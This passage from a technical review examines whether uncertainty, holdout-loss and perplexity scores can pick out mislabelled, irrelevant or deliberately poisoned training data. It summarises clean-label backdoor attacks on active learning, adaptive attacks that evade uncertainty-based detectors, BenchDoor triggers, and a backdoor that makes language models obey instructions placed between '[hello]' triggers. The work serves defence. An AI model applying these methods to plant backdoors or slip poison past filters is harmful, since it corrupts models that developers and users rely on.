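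The second method used a neural network to adjust the uncertainties, which can change how they rank. It nearly eliminated the miscalibration on familiar compounds in the main fluorine test but did not make active learning reliably better than random selection. A correction learned from errors on familiar compounds may not hold for compounds containing fluorine, and Dale and colleagues found cases where calibration improved on familiar data but worsened on unfamiliar data.

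The fluorine compounds did receive larger uncertainties than familiar ones in that test, but the score did not rank them usefully against each other. All five networks had trained on the same data without fluorine, and how much their predictions differed on a particular fluorine compound was a poor guide to how much they would learn from its label.

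## Scores that also measure whether an example is useful

Uncertainty about an example's label is at best a proxy for how much the label would improve the model, and for the fluorine compounds it was a poor proxy. Two other scores estimate the improvement more directly. Expected predictive information gain (EPIG) estimates how much a label would reduce uncertainty about target inputs, meaning inputs like those the finished model will handle. Reducible holdout loss estimates how much training on an example would lower the model's loss on data held back from training. Both scores depend on a sample of the data the developer cares about, and they can be inaccurate if that sample is bad.

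### Information about target inputs

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues propose EPIG in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* as a replacement for BALD. The idea goes back to a 1992 paper by David MacKay, who called it mean marginal information gain. For a candidate x and target inputs x*,

EPIG(x) = average over x* of [H(prediction at x*) − expected H(prediction at x* once the label of x is known)]

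The bracket is the mutual information between the candidate's label and the target's label. It is zero when the two labels are independent under the model.

A regression with two weights shows how EPIG differs from BALD. Let y = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + noise, where the noise has variance 1 and the weights have independent standard normal priors. The only target input is (1, 0), so predictions there depend on w1 but not w2. In this model, EPIG equals −½ ln(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the candidate's label and the target's label.

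| Candidate | BALD | EPIG |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 2.31 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| (10, 0) | 2.31 | 0.34 |

BALD scores (0, 10) much higher than (1, 0), because a label at (0, 10) would reveal a lot about w2. EPIG gives (0, 10) a score of 0, since w2 has no effect on the target. For (1, 0), the candidate's label and the target's label each have variance 2, and their covariance is 1, so their correlation r is 0.5 and EPIG is 0.14.

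The candidate (10, 0) is as remote as (0, 10), yet it has the highest EPIG of the three. A remote input gets a low EPIG only if, under the model, its label is irrelevant to the target. EPIG would still rank (10, 0) first if the linear relation stopped holding before x1 = 10, or if the input came from a corrupted file. EPIG also fails to flag the tractor that both ensemble members confidently misclassify. One label can provide information about another only through the parameters, so EPIG is never higher than BALD, which is zero for the tractor.

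Bickford Smith and colleagues also prove that data can score high on one measure and close to zero on the other. Suppose a model with an RBF kernel has to predict values between x = 0 and x = 1, and an annotator labels 100 inputs at x = 100, 200, ..., 10,000. Each label yields about 0.35 of information about the function, or 35 in total, but practically none of it is about the function between 0 and 1.

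### Pools that differ from the target data

In a test with two-dimensional inputs, Bickford Smith and colleagues gave each method a pool of 100,000 candidates and a budget of 50 labels. BALD did far worse than random selection because it kept choosing inputs at the edges of the space, and its results got worse as they enlarged the pool. EPIG did not have this problem.

They then built three pools from MNIST digits. In the first, all ten digits were equally common. In the second, each digit from 5 to 9 was ten times as common as each digit from 0 to 4, although the target data contained all ten equally. The third pool also contained all ten digits equally, but the task was only to tell 1s from 7s, so about 80% of the pool was irrelevant. Any other digit that a method selected was labelled "neither". EPIG beat BALD and random selection on all three pools, and its lead over BALD was by far the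 largest on the third.

These runs gave EPIG unlabelled samples of the target data. When Bickford Smith and colleagues drew the target inputs from the pool instead, EPIG still did well, even on the third pool, where most of those inputs were digits that the task didn't involve. So part of its advantage over BALD must come from something other than information about which inputs are relevant. A typical pool image, even an irrelevant one, may be a better guide to useful labels than the extreme images that BALD tends to select.

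The EPIG paper argues against filtering out irrelevant inputs first, as the open-set methods do, because a developer may not be able to judge relevance at the start. An input that looks unlike the target data may also share features with it that make its label informative. But EPIG takes more computation than BALD. For classification, BALD needs one set of predictions per candidate, while EPIG has to combine each candidate's predictions with those for every sampled target.

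Kirsch and colleagues ran a test closer to OOD detection by mixing MNIST digits with Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes and shoes. Only one of the two collections was relevant to the task. They used a variant of EPIG, joint EPIG (JEPIG), which is the candidate's current BALD score minus the BALD score it would have if the model were also trained on the labels of the target inputs. Suppose the task is to classify digits, and a digit has a BALD score of 0.4 that would fall to 0.1 after this extra training. Its JEPIG is 0.3. A shoe might have a BALD score of 0.6 both before and after, because training on more digits doesn't help with shoes, so its JEPIG is 0.

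JEPIG led to better classifiers than BALD in all four versions of this experiment and selected fewer irrelevant images in three of them. With CIFAR-10 photographs and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it did better in all but one version. BALD often does worse than random selection on mixed pools, so beating BALD doesn't establish that JEPIG would beat random selection there. JEPIG also had access to 1,000 to 2,000 unlabelled target images.

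### Subtracting the loss that will not go away

JEPIG subtracts the uncertainty that target data would leave in place. Reducible holdout loss applies the same idea to examples that already have labels, which is the usual situation when training on web data. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt*, start from the question of which example would most improve predictions on a holdout set. Answering it directly would mean training on every candidate in turn. Bayes' rule gives an equivalent quantity that avoids this:

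Improvement on the holdout set = current loss on the example − loss on the example after also training on the holdout set

The second loss would still require a new model after every training step. Mindermann and colleagues therefore train one small model on the holdout set alone and use its losses throughout:

Reducible holdout loss = loss under the current model − loss under the holdout model

At each step, the method draws a batch of random examples, for example 320, and trains on the 32 with the highest scores. The shortcuts used to compute the scores change the ranking. On handwritten digits, the rank correlation with a version of the score that takes much more computation was 0.63 when the holdout model was never updated, and 0.51 when that model was also smaller.

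Three invented images illustrate the score.

| Image | Current loss | Holdout model's loss | Reducible holdout loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 4.6 | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| Redundant | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| New and learnable | 2.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

Both models give the mislabelled image's recorded label a probability of about 1%, because nothing in the holdout data supports labelling a cat as a lorry. The redundant image has almost no loss left to reduce. The current model gives the new image's correct label a probability of 10%, but the holdout model gives it 74%, so the label evidently can be learned. Selection by loss alone would choose the mislabelled image first, while reducible holdout loss ranks the new image far above the other two.

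An OOD image is likely to have a high loss under both models, so its score will be low too. Redundant images also get low scores, so a low score doesn't show that something is wrong with an image. The mislabelled image scores slightly higher than the redundant one, so it could still be selected from a batch with no new images. The holdout model's loss separates the two much better, at 4.5 for the mislabelled image and 0.04 for the redundant one. But that loss is a poor way to choose training data. When Mindermann and colleagues selected the images with the lowest holdout loss, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 60%, compared with 87% for random selection. The disagreement measures that Hofman and colleagues compared showed the same trade-off between detection and selection.

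### Label noise and web photographs

To test the effect of wrong labels, Mindermann and colleagues changed 10% of the labels at random and recorded which examples each method selected. High-loss selection picked mostly mislabeled examples, while reducible holdout loss tended to avoid them. The table gives final accuracy in percent. CINIC-10 is a larger dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.

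| Dataset | Highest loss | Random | Reducible holdout loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 87 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% wrong labels | 28 | 85 | 91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 42 | 54 | 61 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% wrong labels | 4 | 50 | 60 |
| CINIC-10 | 36 | 80 | 83 |
| CINIC-10, 10% wrong labels | 16 | 78 | 82 |
| Clothing-1M | 65 | 70 | 72 |

Wrong labels lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points with random selection, but by 62 points with high-loss selection on CIFAR-10. The drop was larger there because the mislabeled tenth of the pool supplied most of the training examples.

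Some of the advantage over random selection in these figures probably comes from extra labels. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, half the training data was held out, and only reducible holdout loss used it. In another experiment, Mindermann and colleagues split the training data in two and scored each half with a model trained on the other, so they needed no separate holdout set. Reducible holdout loss then led random selection by only 0.3 points in final accuracy on CIFAR-100, at 68.1% against 67.8%. Training was still faster, reaching 65% accuracy in 87 passes through the data instead of 142.

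Clothing-1M is the most relevant of these datasets to web filtering. It contains over a million clothing photographs from the web, divided into 14 classes, and many of the photographs are mislabeled. Averaged over several network types, selection by reducible holdout loss took 18 times fewer training steps than random selection to reach the same accuracy. With the network in the table, its final accuracy was also 2 points higher. The holdout model had trained on a tenth of the same noisy data and was only 62% accurate.

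A holdout set can therefore be useful even if it contains errors. When the errors are scattered at random, the holdout model can't learn from them which other images will be mislabelled, so its loss on mislabelled images stays high. If the errors follow a pattern, however, the model can learn it, and its loss on images mislabelled in the same way can fall.

Selecting by this score may also underrepresent rare but legitimate data. In a version of CIFAR-100 where 20 common classes supplied 80% of the images, reducible holdout loss selected somewhat fewer images from the rare classes than random selection did. Mindermann and colleagues consider this correct if the finished model will rarely encounter those classes. They also warn that the method could help or harm minority groups and that this effect needs study.

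### Both ideas in more recent work

Researchers have since applied the holdout idea to fine-tuning language models. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, avoid training a holdout model by putting holdout examples into the prompt:

Score = loss on the response − loss on the response with holdout examples in the prompt

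By default, the method uses the three holdout examples most similar to the candidate. If seeing these makes the response easier to predict, the score is positive. The method then gives each candidate a weight, from 0 for the lowest score in its batch to 1 for the highest, rather than discarding low-scoring candidates. With the three scores from the invented images, the weights would be 1 for the new example, 0.05 for the mislabelled one and 0 for the redundant one.

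On two instruction datasets and four models, a judge model compared responses with reference answers. It preferred the responses of models trained with the new score's weights to those of models trained with equal weights in 71% to 85% of comparisons. Against models weighted by the original reducible holdout loss, the rate was 47% to 54%, so the two scores worked about equally well, but the new one added only 1.5% to training time instead of roughly 10%. Zhang and colleagues trained each model only once for these comparisons. The equal-weight models were also trained on the whole dataset, so the results don't show how a subset chosen by the new score would compare with a random subset of the same size.

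They also corrupted some of the worked solutions in a set of school math problems. Weighting brought accuracy to slightly below that of a model trained on the uncorrupted set. This result for a language model was similar to the earlier one for image classifiers trained with wrong labels.

Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Data Selection*, apply a related idea to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. They look for text on which models' losses predict how well those models do on benchmarks, then train a small, fast classifier to find more of it. They report better results than two established web filters, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, for 3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. Their score also depends on a choice of target, in this case the benchmarks, although it doesn't subtract a holdout loss.

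Most work on EPIG does not involve language models. *When, Where, How* (2026) computes EPIG with a pretrained model for tabular data. The method adds a candidate to the model's input with each possible label and measures how the target predictions change. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) derives a version that weights some target labels more than others.

*Prediction-Oriented Subsampling from Data Streams* (2025) adapts EPIG to data that already have labels by using the recorded label instead of averaging over simulated ones. The score therefore takes account of a label that the model considered very unlikely, but it still measures only how much the label reduces uncertainty, so it does not solve the tractor problem. Suppose a model is 99% sure of one rule, and a surprising label leaves it evenly split between that rule and another. If the two rules predict different classes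 for a target input, the entropy there rises from 0.06 to 0.69, so the label scores −0.64. It ranks below a label that teaches the model nothing, which would score 0, even though it exposes a confident error.

### How poison would score

All these experiments used random errors or irrelevant images, not deliberately planted examples, so we have to infer from the formulas how poisoned examples would score.

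The table uses the earlier example of film reviews in which an attacker plants the phrase "a proper Tuesday film" so that the classifier will call any review containing it positive. At the start of training, the classifier gives both classes equal probability, so its loss on every review is 0.69. The other losses are invented. A contaminated holdout set contains enough planted reviews for the holdout model to learn to associate the phrase with the positive label.

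| Review | Score with a clean holdout set | Score with a contaminated holdout set |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, favourable, labelled positive | 0.69 − 0.05 = 0.64 | 0.69 − 0.05 = 0.64 |
| Planted, favourable, labelled positive | 0.69 − 0.05 = 0.64 | 0.69 − 0.02 = 0.67 |
| Planted, hostile, labelled positive | 0.69 − 4.50 = −3.81 | 0.69 − 0.10 = 0.59 |

With a clean holdout set, the hostile planted review has by far the lowest score, because the holdout model has learned what hostile reviews look like and gives the false label a probability of about 1%. Reducible holdout loss should therefore protect against mislabeled poison, which high-loss selection would tend to pick.

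It does not, however, protect against clean-label poison. The favourable planted review has a correct label that is easy to learn from the rest of the text, so it scores the same as an honest review. An attacker could even aim for a high score by writing reviews that are unambiguous but unlike those the classifier has already learned.

Contamination of the holdout set does more damage later in training. By then the classifier has learned the honest reviews, and their scores are close to zero. If it has not yet learned the trick, its loss on a hostile planted review might be 4.5. The contaminated holdout model's loss is 0.1, so the review scores 4.4 and is selected for training ahead of the honest ones. If the holdout set comes from the same crawl as the training data, as in the Clothing-1M experiment, planted text will probably be about as common in both.

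EPIG scores an example before its label is known, so a false label can't affect any scores until the model has trained on that label. An attacker could influence the selection through the target inputs instead. If the developer draws these from the pool and a third of the pool is planted text, about a third of the target inputs will be planted too. EPIG will then favour examples whose labels would help the model predict planted text.

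For misaligned data, the holdout set lets the score reflect what the developer wants, which ordinary uncertainty scores can't do. The courteous answer that explains how to get into a neighbour's wireless network probably becomes easier to predict, and so scores higher, if the holdout set contains only polite, well-organised answers to harmless questions. If the holdout set also contains refusals of similar requests, the answer should become harder to predict and its score should fall. But the developer would have to think to include such refusals beforehand.

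## Experiments with inputs altered to change the uncertainty score

The predictions about poison under EPIG and reducible holdout loss came from formulas, but researchers have tested the simpler scores by altering images solely to change a model's uncertainty. Small alterations often moved an image far up or down the ranking. In the most direct test on active learning, *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) got about 90% of their poisoned images selected, where random selection would have picked 10%. The advantage disappeared when they had no access to the scoring model.

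### Raising the score or lowering it

To plant an example in a training set, an attacker has to know how the developer uses the uncertainty score, because the example needs a high score to be chosen by an active learner but a low one to pass a filter that discards uncertain examples. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) calls an attack that raises uncertainty an under-confidence attack, and one that lowers it an over-confidence attack.

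An alteration that succeeds against one policy usually has the opposite effect on the other. A pipeline that applies both, like ActivePrune, may still be vulnerable because its two scores come from different models. A planted review could pass both stages if it had low perplexity under one model and high classification uncertainty under the other.

An attacker who targets data selection only has to change the uncertainty score, whether or not the predicted class is right. This leaves more freedom than in most research on adversarial examples, where the usual aim is to change an image slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong class. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) found that attacks on the uncertainty estimate alone manipulated it more effectively than attacks that also had to cause a wrong prediction.

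### Detectors that failed once attackers took them into account

Some researchers hoped to use uncertainty to detect adversarial examples. If altered images lie away from natural ones, a model should have seen little similar training data, so its uncertainty should be high. *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) reported that the predictive entropy of networks with dropout left on at test time could distinguish adversarial images from ordinary test images.

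Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, compared entropy with mutual information, the quantity that BALD computes. Mutual information avoids entropy's false alarms on ambiguous images, but Smith and Gal pointed out that an ordinary attack can keep both scores low. The attack pushes the probability of the attacker's chosen class towards 1, which lowers entropy as a side effect, and mutual information can never be higher than entropy. If the average prediction for an altered image is (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), the entropy is 0.06, so BALD is at most 0.06 out of a possible 1.10.

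Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested a detector that measures how much a network's predictions vary between dropout passes. On MNIST, it caught 96% of the adversarial images from two simple attacks, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary images. It caught 75% of those from a stronger attack. None of these attacks took the detector into account. Carlini and Wagner then designed an adaptive attack, one made to evade a particular defence, and it fooled the detector 98% of the time. They also got past the nine other detectors in their study. The 96% rate therefore applies only to attackers who don't try to evade the detector, and someone planting training data would have good reason to try.

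*On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes how changes too small to see made several uncertainty methods assign very high confidence to out-of-distribution images.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, tried both raising and lowering one model's uncertainty. They trained a small Bayesian network on MNIST digits and used pictures of the letters A to J as OOD inputs. Before any attack, the letters generally had higher entropy than the digits. Raising the entropy of digits was easier than lowering that of letters, but a change of total size 0.5 nearly erased the difference between the two groups. That is about 0.02 per pixel if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over all 784 pixels.

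They then simulated a filter that keeps the images with the lowest entropy. Without an attack, it kept mostly digits, and the network classified the kept images accurately. After the attack, accuracy on the kept images fell sharply at every threshold. The attack seems to have altered the digits as well as the letters. Someone planting data can alter only their own images, so the drop probably overstates what one attacker could do. The network was also tiny, with two hidden layers of ten units each.

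Raising entropy is easier, probably because an image classifier usually has a boundary between classes close to any given image, and predictions near a boundary are uncertain. A regression has no class boundaries. In the one-weight model discussed earlier, after 10,000 observations at x = 1, an attacker would have to move the input to about x = 47 to raise BALD to 0.1. Arce and colleagues also expected attacks on uncertainty to have little success in a linear regression with plenty of data. When they reduced the data to ten observations, the attack mostly pushed inputs away from the training data.

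### Early attacks on active learning

An attacker can exploit the preference for uncertain examples. *Adversarial Learning* (Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2017) showed this with a simple linear classifier of handwritten 5s and 6s, trained by requesting one label per round. In each round, a simulated attacker added one image to the pool, placed on the current boundary between the two classes and chosen to be as unhelpful as possible. Uncertainty-based selection picked the attacker's image every time. It performed best of all the selection rules tested when there was no attack, but worst under attack.

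The review *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) describes an earlier attack of this kind that relied on partly wrong labels. Miller and colleagues avoided this by taking the labels from a classifier trained on the complete dataset. But some of their planted images were visibly a 5 laid over a 6, so a human annotator might have rejected them, just as the annotators in Baum and Lang's experiment could not label hybrid characters. On an easier problem with two-dimensional inputs, the attack only delayed learning.

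In *Double-Cross Attacks*, Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021) planted images that plainly belonged to the attacker's chosen class, so that a human annotator would give them that label. Each image carried a faint trigger, tuned so that margin-based selection would choose the image. On ImageNet, the retrained network assigned over 90% of test images with the trigger to the attacker's class. When the attacker could see only the network's top class and not its probabilities, that share averaged 68% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on SVHN. These tests used a somewhat stronger trigger than the training images did.

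A June 2020 experiment repeated the selection and labelling steps on SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning platform, with the researchers' own network as the victim. All the triggered images met the platform's default rule for requesting a label, a margin below 0.5. Paid annotators then gave 98.1% of them the correct label, which was also the one the attacker wanted, compared with 99.1% of ordinary images. Checking labels is therefore little defence against clean-label poisoning, because the poisoned images are labelled correctly.

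### Poisoned images optimised for selection

Zhi and colleagues studied clean-label poison in pools where all the images were unfamiliar. They trained networks on the original training images of Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For the pool, they corrupted each test image with effects such as blur or noise until the network misclassified it. In each of ten rounds, the active learner selected 1% of the pool for labelling, using entropy, margin or least confidence.

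The simulated attacker knows the network and can alter 0.5% or 1% of the pool, all from one class. The attacker adds one of two known triggers to these images, either CL (a small, faint patch) or SIG (a faint wave pattern over the whole image). For "optimised" poison, the attacker also changes the images to raise their entropy. The success rate is the share of test images with the trigger that the final network assigns to the attacker's class. Since each dataset has ten classes, a rate of about 10% means that the trigger has no effect.

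With the SIG trigger and 0.5% poison on CIFAR-10, entropy selection picked 29.1% of the unoptimised poison and 89.4% of the optimised poison, while random selection picked about 9%. The pool contains about 10,000 images, 50 of them poisoned, so with optimised poison roughly 45 of the first 100 images sent to the annotator were poisoned. The final attack success rate was 43.7%, compared with 16.4% under random selection. When Zhi and colleagues forced all the poison into the first round, the rate rose only to 46.0%. A developer monitoring ordinary accuracy would not have noticed the attack, because accuracy on clean corrupted images was 55.2% with poison and 55.0% without.

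The table gives percentages for entropy selection at 0.5% poison. Random selection picks about 10% of the poison in every row. Both success columns are for optimised poison.

| Dataset and trigger | Unoptimised poison selected | Optimised poison selected | Success with random selection | Success with entropy selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, CL | 2.0 | 62.2 | 13.3 | 20.2 |
| CIFAR-10, CL | 14.9 | 81.0 | 10.8 | 25.0 |
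| Fashion-MNIST, SIG | 20.6 | 86.2 | 18.1 | 29.0 |
| CIFAR-10, SIG | 29.1 | 89.4 | 16.4 | 43.7 |
| SVHN, SIG | 85.4 | 100.0 | 64.6 | 93.0 |

(The paper prints identical selection rates for both triggers on SVHN at 0.5% poison, which looks like a copying error. At 1% they differ widely, with 43.6% of unoptimised SIG poison selected in the first round and none of the CL poison, so the 85.4% more likely belongs to SIG.)

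The column for unoptimised poison gives the most direct evidence on whether entropy reveals poison. Its rates range from 2.0% to 85.4%, depending on the trigger and the dataset. A developer who treated high entropy as a warning sign would have caught most of the poison on SVHN but almost none of the CL poison on Fashion-MNIST. The attacker had made that CL poison from high-entropy images, but adding the trigger lowered their entropy so much that the active learner chose none of them in the first round.

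However, a filter that discards high-entropy images would easily catch optimised poison. On CIFAR-10 with the SIG trigger, removing the 1% of images with the highest entropy before labelling would have removed about nine-tenths of the poison. But the filter would also remove the kind of image that active learning is meant to find. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note this conflict for anomaly detectors in general.

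High selection rates don't always produce a working backdoor. With the CL trigger on CIFAR-10, entropy selection picked 81.0% of the optimised poisoned images, but the attack succeeded 25.0% of the time, compared with 55.1% when all the poison was forced into the first round. The extra changes that raise entropy may weaken the trigger. On SVHN, the CL trigger had no effect even when the network trained on every poisoned image. The paper's highest success rate, 94%, comes from the SIG trigger on SVHN with 1% poison, but random selection already gave 84% there, so the CIFAR-10 results are better evidence of what the uncertainty score adds.

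*Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning* (Mendez, 2025), a master's thesis, also found that attack success depended heavily on the dataset. Attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on MNIST with 1% poison, but were less effective on CIFAR-10 and against ResNet networks. Poisoning images that the active learner had already selected worked better than poisoning the pool beforehand, so selection apparently kept some of the poison out.

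### Would a secret scorer help?

Zhi and colleagues also built poisoned inputs with one network and tested them on an active learner whose network had a different architecture or different random starting weights. The learner's selection of poisoned inputs and the attack's success both dropped to about the level of random selection, even with common techniques for making attacks transfer between models. They give no figures for this test. Their explanation is that networks with similar accuracy can be uncertain about quite different images.

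Keeping the scorer secret would therefore have removed the attacker's advantage in these experiments, but not all of the danger. Random selection still picks about a tenth of the poisoned examples, which was enough for the SIG trigger to reach a 65% success rate on SVHN.

Arce and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they attacked a Bayesian network that predicts wine quality from 11 chemical measurements, trying to change both the predicted quality and its uncertainty. The attack was nearly as strong when the attacker didn't know the architecture or had only a third of the training data. It became much weaker only when the attacker was limited to the seven least useful measurements. The result probably differs because this network had just three hidden units. Two models that small, trained on similar data, will probably learn nearly the same function, whereas large image classifiers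 can agree on most labels and still differ in where they are uncertain.

In Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues' experiments, the attacker didn't know the model's architecture or parameters but could submit images and see its predictions. Preparing an attack took up to about 520,000 submissions. A developer therefore has to keep the scorer's outputs secret as well as its parameters, and limiting submissions could make such an attack harder. A developer who scores the pool with a publicly released model can't keep the scorer secret, because the attacker can download the same model.

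### Randomised and multiple scorers

Miller and colleagues randomised the selection rule. In each round, their learner used uncertainty with some probability and otherwise chose the example with the greatest expected benefit. When it used uncertainty only a quarter of the time, its error fell quickly and steadily despite the attack. Without an attack, all mixtures of the two rules performed similarly.

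This may work less well when the poisoned inputs are already in the pool, because they can remain there until a round that uses uncertainty. If a developer filled a quarter of each batch by entropy and the rest at random, the first batch in the CIFAR-10 experiment could still include 25 of the 50 poisoned images.

Poisoned images left in the pool may become less likely to be selected, however. Using margin sampling, the active learner in that experiment picked 32.4% of the optimised poison in the first round and another 3.1 percentage points over the next nine. Random selection from the remaining pool would have added about 6 points. Zhi and colleagues suggest that retraining moves the class boundaries, so images tuned to the old network become less uncertain. But the network had also trained on some of the poison, which should make it more confident about other images with the same trigger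 and label. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

Randomness inside the scorer gives less protection. Carlini and Wagner defeated a randomized dropout detector with an adaptive attack that worked against many random versions of the network at once.

Zhi and colleagues propose randomising or combining acquisition functions but report no test of it. In their results, entropy selected 89.4% of the poison and margin selected only 35.5% of the same poison, which suggests that a different formula can help against an attacker who doesn't expect it. An image whose probability is spread over many classes has high entropy but not necessarily a small margin. An attacker who knows that the developer uses both formulas could aim for an even split over all ten classes, which gives the highest possible entropy and the smallest possible margin.

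Scoring the pool with several separately trained models looks more promising, because the poison transferred poorly from one network to another. An image with an extremely high uncertainty score under one model and typical scores under the others might be worth inspecting. Models also disagree this way on ordinary images, so the false-alarm rate would have to be measured. An attacker with copies of all the models could also optimise against them together.

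### Confidence stated in words

Language models can also report how sure they are, for example as a percentage. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that altered wording and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) could seriously distort these reports. The study is about models in deployment, not data selection, but a pipeline that asks a language model to rate its confidence in each document would face a similar risk, because an attacker may have written the document.

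## Perplexity and loss on deliberately poisoned text

Researchers test whether uncertainty scores reveal poisoned text by mixing known poison with clean examples, scoring everything with a language model and checking whether the poison gets higher scores. For fine-tuning data, the score can be either the perplexity of the input, such as a question or a review, or the loss on the recorded output given the input. In several recent experiments, the poison scored lower than the clean text, so a filter that discards high-scoring examples would have kept it.

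### Poison with lower perplexity than clean text

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, ran both versions. BenchDoor is a family of attacks in which the poisoned data also raise a model's score on a benchmark, which gives developers a reason to use them. The three tasks had different triggers:

- MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions. The trigger is a change of format, from "A." to "(A)", and the recorded answer is always the first option, which is wrong.
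- TweetEval asks for the sentiment of tweets. The trigger is the topic of artificial intelligence, and the recorded label is always "negative".
- FalseReject contains harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The trigger is a request about preventing self-harm or reducing the harm from drugs, and the recorded response is a refusal.

Two small language models fine-tuned on the poisoned training sets gave the attacker's output on 92% to 100% of new inputs containing the trigger. To see whether a filter could have caught the poisoned inputs, Wu and colleagues used GPT-2, an older language model, to compare their perplexity with that of an equal number of clean inputs. The last column gives the share of poisoned inputs caught by a threshold that flags at most 5% of the clean ones.

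| Task | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | AUROC | Poison caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 24.65 | 20.70 | 0.414 | 2.8% |
| TweetEval | 233.11 | 59.01 | 0.098 | 0% |
| FalseReject | 92.39 | 34.76 | 0.084 | 0% |

Flagging 5% of all inputs at random would have caught about 5% of the poison, so the perplexity filter did worse than chance on every task. An AUROC of 0.098 means that in about 90% of pairs of one clean and one poisoned input, the clean input looked more suspicious. Using such a filter would slightly raise the poisoned share of the training data. In the TweetEval training set, where 1,000 of the 10,000 examples are poisoned, discarding 5% of the clean examples and none of the poison would raise that share from 10% to about 10.5%.

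The two lowest AUROCs probably reflect where the text came from more than the poisoning. The poisoned TweetEval inputs were generated texts about AI, while the clean ones were real tweets, which tend to be full of abbreviations, usernames and hashtags. Language models mostly generate text to which they assign high probability, and other language models usually assign it high probability too. In FalseReject, the poisoned inputs are ordinary requests that a clean dataset could also contain. Only the response is wrong, and the perplexity of the input doesn't depend on the response. MMLU gives the fairest comparison, because the poisoned and clean questions come from the same source and differ mainly in the brackets. The poisoned questions still had lower perplexity there, but the difference was small.

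### The same pattern in other kinds of poison

In *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately lowered the perplexity of their poisoned inputs. The attack trains a model to ignore the user's real instruction and obey any instruction placed between two copies of a trigger, "[hello], [hello]". Each poisoned input contains the real instruction, the trigger, a second instruction, the trigger again and then the real instruction once more. Repeating the real instruction lowers perplexity because a language model can predict the second copy from the first. For example, if all three instructions are equally long, and the first two each have a perplexity of 20 and the repeated one 1.5, the whole input without the trigger has a perplexity of about 8.4, compared with 20 without the repetition.

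The poisoned inputs had lower average perplexity than the clean ones under three language models: 1.28 against 1.53, 1.93 against 2.96, and 1.75 against 2.63. These values are very low for English text, possibly because the inputs share a fixed template, so the comparison within each model matters more than the values. When Chen and colleagues removed the trigger, average perplexity fell by only 0.03 to 0.06, too little for a filter to locate the trigger.

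Poisoned image captions show a similar difference. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attacks CLIP, a model that learns from pairs of images and captions, by generating captions that describe the wrong kind of object. These captions had a perplexity of 409, compared with 755 for the original web text. Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy and bad grammar in the web captions, which their generator avoids.

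*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) reports an average perplexity of 7.8 for biased responses written by a model and 14.1 for harmless responses from the same training set. These averages don't show how much the two groups overlap, and a few very unusual harmless responses could account for much of the difference. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) gives more direct evidence about overlap. In its comparison of 100 poisoned and 100 clean chains of reasoning, a threshold that removed 15% of the poisoned chains also removed 18% of the clean ones.

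Other anomaly detectors have also performed poorly on fluent poison. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three text-specific detectors and a language model that judged each example's quality. Most configurations found no poison, and the best had an F1 score of 0.378.

### Loss before and after the model learns the trigger

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the poisoned data for two epochs, or passes through the data, and then ranked the examples by loss on the recorded output. Nearly every poisoned BenchDoor output had a lower loss than nearly every clean output, even though the poisoned outputs are all wrong. Using high loss to flag poisoned examples gave an AUROC of 0.029 for MMLU and 0.000 for both TweetEval and FalseReject.

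By that stage, the poisoned examples were the easiest in the dataset. Once a model has learned that bracketed letters mean "choose the first option", it can answer those questions without knowing the subjects. The fine-tuned models answered only 59% to 64% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly. If a model gives the recorded answer a probability of 0.99 on a triggered question and 0.6 on an ordinary one, its losses are 0.01 and 0.51. The tweet labels are also easy to predict, because tweets on one topic always have the same label. So are the refusals, which are probably much more alike than helpful answers to different questions.

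Before fine-tuning, poisoned examples should instead have high loss, because a model that knows the right answer to a triggered question gives the recorded wrong answer a low probability. The loss then falls as the model learns the trigger. This may explain why Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, found that the ordinary high-loss filter could remove many poisoned examples while discarding a moderate amount of clean data. They describe the overall protection as only moderate.

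Their method of choosing poison also made it easier to catch. To teach a model that "James Bond" signals a positive label, they looked for texts that mention him often and that a language model thinks are negative:

Poison score = scaled count of the trigger phrase − scaled probability of the positive label

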